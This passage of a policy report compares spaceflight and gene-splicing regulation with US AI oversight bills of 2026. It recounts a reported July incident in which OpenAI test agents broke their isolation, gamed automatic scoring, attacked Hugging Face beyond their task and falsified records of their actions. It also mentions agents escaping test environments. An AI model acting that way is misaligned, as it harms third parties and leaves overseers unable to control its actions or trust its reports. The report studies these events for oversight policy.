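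The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not allowed for the possibility that a single pilot error could destroy the craft. It also criticized the FAA, which had waived its own requirement for an analysis of human error and whose staff were unsure which questions they could ask. The company's analysis mattered to the crew, and Congress had left the FAA the job of protecting the public, but the same failure could threaten both groups. The ban on occupant rules had therefore made it harder for the FAA to protect the public.

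Alsbury's death met the condition for an exception, so the FAA could have made a rule about the tail. It appears to have relied instead on changes to its permit reviews and on voluntary guidance. A binding rule would have achieved little once the operator, Virgin Galactic, added a device to prevent early unlocking. The exception lets the FAA regulate a feature that has caused an accident, but the next accident may well have a different cause. In November 2015, about a year after the accident, Congress extended the learning period by eight years.

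The exception for near misses may also be narrower than it looks. In September 2022 the engine of a Blue Origin rocket failed on a flight that carried experiments but no people, and the capsule's escape system pulled it clear. The company also flew passengers on this type of rocket, but the failure probably did not count as a near miss under the law because nobody was aboard. The FAA could still investigate under its duty to protect the public, and it required 21 corrective actions before the rocket flew again.

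### The case for a learning period and the reply

Companies argue that it is too early to know which rules would make people safer. Some use winged craft that drop from an aircraft and others use capsules on top of a rocket, so a detailed rule written for one design might prevent improvements in another. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, a statement by an advocacy group, calls for the ban to last at least eight more years and points out that it is only partial, because the FAA can act after a serious injury.

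This argument was fairly strong in 2004, when hardly anyone had flown on a private spacecraft. The history of gene splicing also gives it some support, since NIH's early rules were too strict and took years to correct. But the FAA has disagreed with the industry about more recent extensions. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the agency thought both it and the companies were ready to move to a new system, while the main industry groups wanted to wait until their business was more mature.

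By May 2025 no paying passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died on a commercial human spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. But there have been few flights to learn from. GAO counted 38 commercial space operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2023. If each had carried a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal accident, the chance of no deaths across all 38 would have been about two in three. Even at a risk of 1 in 13 per flight, it would have been about one in twenty.

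Waiting for more flights would improve this evidence only slowly. Officials could learn faster from technical faults and minor failures, but companies do not have to share everything they find under the learning period. A better version of the learning period might have let the FAA collect this information from the start while still delaying detailed design rules.

The end of the ban will not bring immediate protection either. In 2023 the FAA expected a final rule to take about five years, although it had already set up a committee to gather the industry's advice. If those five years start in January 2028, the FAA will issue the rule around 2033, almost three decades after Congress first told it to wait.

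Such a delay is tolerable, if at all, because an accident on a private spacecraft would kill only the few people aboard. Investigators could examine the wreckage, and the company could correct the fault before anyone flew again. The exceptions in the law depend on accidents being limited and correctable in this way, since they give the FAA power only after someone has died or come close to dying.

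## Artificial intelligence: the federal testing center and the proposals of 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, has an office that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The office can't order developers to do anything. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Members of Congress have since made several proposals to give the government real power over the most capable systems, but none had passed by early December.

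### From safety institute to testing center

The office began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced at a summit in Britain in November 2023. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, it had an initial budget of $10 million and no direct regulatory authority. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, and it tested one of Anthropic's models jointly with the British government.

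Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a week before the renaming he said of AI, "we're not going to regulate it".

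By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but President Trump now uses the word for AI in general. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he thinks "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

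NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and tests AI systems for abilities that could threaten national security. Like the nanotechnology coordination office, it also has to help the industry, which it does by opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. That is an odd instruction for a body set up to anticipate harm, because nobody can demonstrate some of the most serious risks until they happen.

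The center worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, to develop 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Officials can use such results to decide which risks deserve attention, but the center cannot make a developer change its model.

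In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. In August members of Congress asked why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

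In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House wanted the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps funding.

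The center was publishing again by early December. NIST listed new advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. Both publications give guidance on method, but Congress had asked about the results for particular systems.

A bill to write the center into law passed the House Science Committee unanimously on June 25, 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed $20 million a year, then offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the center harder to abolish, but as the reactor safeguards committee's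 experience shows, it would not guarantee a full workload or the power to give orders.

### What the July incident established

OpenAI's systems broke out during a test of their hacking ability. In early July, the company gave a standard set of hacking problems to tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

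These figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, investigate on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent in less than a week. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents problems with no solution, and these agents looked for ways to trick the automatic scoring instead. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in although they recognized in their written reasoning that this went beyond their task. Some also falsified the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records it examined.

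METR's evidence is good but incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records. Each record was so long that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

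Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments, and METR had already documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

"Before harm" therefore no longer describes AI as a whole. AI agents have broken into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, so a law against that would respond to harm that has already occurred. The catastrophe many researchers fear is a lasting loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The July agents acted outside human direction, but most of their activity ended within days as their runs finished. METR reported nothing close to the catastrophe threshold in one of the bills before Congress, which is more than 50 people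 killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The incident still made it more plausible that capable AI systems will ignore limits and hide what they do, whereas the early gene-splicing experiments made the feared epidemic look less likely. How much more plausible is open to dispute. The agents were pursuing a narrow goal, and they got out partly because they shared software that its makers had not designed to keep users apart. Better isolation might have prevented the incident, but a more capable system might get through that too.

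### The bills and drafts

The main proposals differ mostly in whether a developer would need permission before releasing a model.

| Proposal | Who would be responsible | Main powers | Who would be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | The center, with private auditors that it licenses | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports; fines | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
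| House "kill switch" bill, July | The federal government | Shut down or restrict a model | Models that pose a risk |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Approve models before public release; enforce a ban on superintelligence | Developers of advanced AI |
| Cantwell framework, October | NIST, with government and outside testers | Set standards and test against them; penalties undecided | Developers of the most advanced models |
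| MONITOR Act, about December 1 | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | License each model before release | Developers of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act draft, about December 1 | The center and the Commerce Secretary | Set standards, test inside companies, block models | Developers of the most advanced models |

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their draft a month before the Hugging Face attack. It would require large developers to publish how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally escapes oversight. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day. A year of fines at the maximum rate would equal 73 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but less than 2 per cent for one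 with revenue of $20 billion. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which safety groups strongly opposed.

On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would give responsibility to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of the center, and the largest developers would report incidents to the under secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A computer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Like the spore count on a Mars lander, this number is easy to check but only loosely related to the danger, since better methods could produce an equally capable model with less computing.

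The "kill switch" bill appeared on the same day, in response to the attack. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This emergency power resembles the one EPA used to suspend the ice-minus permit. Such a power works only if officials learn of the danger in time, so it depends on a separate rule requiring companies to report dangers.

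The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Work on advanced AI would stop until the department had written its rules. Developers would then submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it, much as a company applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build a reactor and later to run it. The ban also covers systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans. Read literally, that might include existing systems, given the falsified records METR found.

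In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and their proposal would have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

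In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a framework under which NIST would write binding standards, and government and outside experts would test models continuously (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The framework has no legislative text, and Cantwell took no part in negotiations over a separate bill that the Senate's Republican leader was preparing. She had earlier co-sponsored a Senate bill that only asked the center for voluntary standards, so the summer's events seem to have changed what she thought necessary.

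Support widened in November. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety on November 19 and cited the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The same day, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the plan that became the SAFE AI Act (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the center track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

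The draft of the SAFE AI Act came out around the start of December, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would put a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act requires a licence for each release but leaves the testing to independent organizations.

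The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, much as the NRC keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. The evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model, which a rule limited to public releases would not have covered. The center could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans in charge of AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

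All these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Asilomar and gain-of-function research as models

People have looked to Asilomar for a way to handle AI for about a decade. In 2017, AI researchers agreed on a set of principles at the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. More than 30,000 people later signed an open letter asking developers to pause their most advanced work, but development sped up. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes from the 1975 meeting that oversight and innovation can coexist. It also warns that the biologists restrained themselves partly to keep Congress from intervening, and that AI companies have the same motive.

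In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, broadcast on American public radio in October, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' example. Some of those leaders were calling for a slowdown, but no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. A pause has to solve this problem first. That was fairly easy in 1974 because the pause was short and covered only a few types of experiment, so a biologist who complied lost little to competitors.

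The essay that *Science* published for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar argued that scientific self-regulation had produced distrust in the long run. That criticism seems more apt for AI than for gene splicing. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

Some people who work on AI safety compare dangerous AI experiments with gain-of-function research, because researchers in both fields may create a hazard in order to study it. The July attack fits this comparison fairly well. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, and the test led to a real attack, just as critics of the ferret experiments had feared that the research would lead to an accidental release. They have also borrowed some terms from biosecurity, such as "dual-use knowledge", an idea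 used in the center's chemistry test. Researchers in both fields face a similar problem in deciding what to publish.

### How well the precedents fit

Private companies develop the most advanced AI, whereas university biologists did most of the early gene splicing. Voluntary restraint is harder for companies, since one that waits may lose customers. But AI developers are easier to find. Only a few firms can afford to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator could keep inspectors at all of them, which NIH could never have done with its grantees' laboratories.

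The advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the US government cannot recall the copies. In this respect, a published model is more like a pathogen whose genetic sequence has appeared in a journal than like a reactor. The center has already tested two Chinese models with published weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

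Government money gives much less leverage over AI developers than it did over biologists. NIH could withdraw a grant, but the large AI developers pay for their own research. The government can still set conditions as a customer. The center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI when agencies buy it. A company that refused the conditions would lose only federal sales, so a purchasing rule would have the same kind of gap as a funding condition, and probably a larger one.

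The center's budget also limits it. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during its brief investigation. Paying for that access would have taken 4 per cent of the center's annual funds, not counting salaries.

The earlier cases are least reassuring on speed. NIH took two years to revise rules it knew were wrong, and EPA took more than seven years to replace a failed voluntary programme. The center and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025 and published the first test 20 months later. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in spring 2027, most of it would begin to apply in autumn 2028.

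Evidence about AI also goes out of date more quickly. What biologists learned about *E. coli* K-12 in 1977 was still true of that strain in 1981. A new AI model may behave differently from the one before it, so each model has to be tested again. A regulator that relaxed its rules because of one model's record would need to be sure that the next model was similar enough for that record to apply.

Some AI hazards are easier to test than biological ones. Researchers can run a system thousands of times, read much of its reasoning and change one condition at a time, none of which was possible with a lunar microbe. Since July, it has been less clear that they can do this safely. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records that investigators later relied on, whereas polyoma could not tamper with the experiment that measured it. Models can also do well on questions that appeared in their training data,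 which is why Scale keeps its chemistry questions secret. Nobody can safely stage a full loss of control, so for that danger regulators would have to rely partly on hypothetical accidents worked out on paper, as Teller's committee did.

Competition between countries is a much larger problem for AI than it was for gene splicing. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China. American and Soviet scientists agreed on limits for planetary protection during the Cold War, which suggests that rivals can keep common rules. But clean spacecraft served both sides' scientific interests, while each government may see faster AI development as a military and economic advantage. A rule that only makes developers report accidents would hardly slow a country down in such a race, but a pause would. Casar acknowledges that some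 people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement.

### The case against early designation, and the reply

Opponents of a strong AI regulator can cite the history of gene splicing. The best experts of 1975 wrote rules that were too strict for ordinary work with the K-12 strain of E. coli, and they understood their subject better than Congress understands AI. NIH could revise its Guidelines without new legislation, but Congress wrote the main chemicals law in 1976 and did not substantially reform it for 40 years. If Congress now writes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations or a list of forbidden abilities into law, that provision may stay in force long after researchers have learned that it was a poor guess.

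Delay would also harm people, though they would be hard to identify. Supporters of the strictest bill expect medical breakthroughs from AI, and a permit system that delayed these by a year could lead to deaths even if every refused model was harmless. Some delayed systems would have helped find and fix the weaknesses that hackers exploit.

Another danger is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. They can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry has complained about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and the bill became public in October. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc,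 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Trump objects on grounds of national power as well as cost, and calls international proposals a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Any bill would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Rep. Obernolte's office answers the point about new competitors by arguing that the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers with very large research spending, and so leaves smaller firms alone. This is a fairly good answer for start-ups, but a firm that grows quickly would still bear the full cost once it reached the threshold.

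Supporters reply that companies already write the rules when there is no regulator. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Anthropic's draft supports this worry about corporate influence more than the opponents' worry that established firms seek heavy rules to keep rivals out, because the draft was lighter than the bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, feared that passing it would have prevented stronger regulation later. Early legislation can therefore do harm by being too weak as well as too strict.

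The argument from ignorance is harder to answer. It is a strong objection to a permanent ban that depends on a definition of superintelligence, because nobody has built one, but a weak objection to reporting rules and access for inspectors, which would reduce the ignorance. METR learned what it did because OpenAI invited it in and, after it pointed out gaps, invited it back twice, but another company could refuse. Trahan wants Congress to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases, and even someone who doubts that the larger catastrophe will happen has reason to want that incident properly investigated.

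The administration has also become less hands-off in practice than in its speeches. In June Trump ordered voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. His Super Intelligence Force, a White House group, has since told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Hashim and colleagues think the administration's current approach already amounts to approving models before release. If so, companies face a form of licensing that Congress never debated, and a later president could drop it without changing any law.
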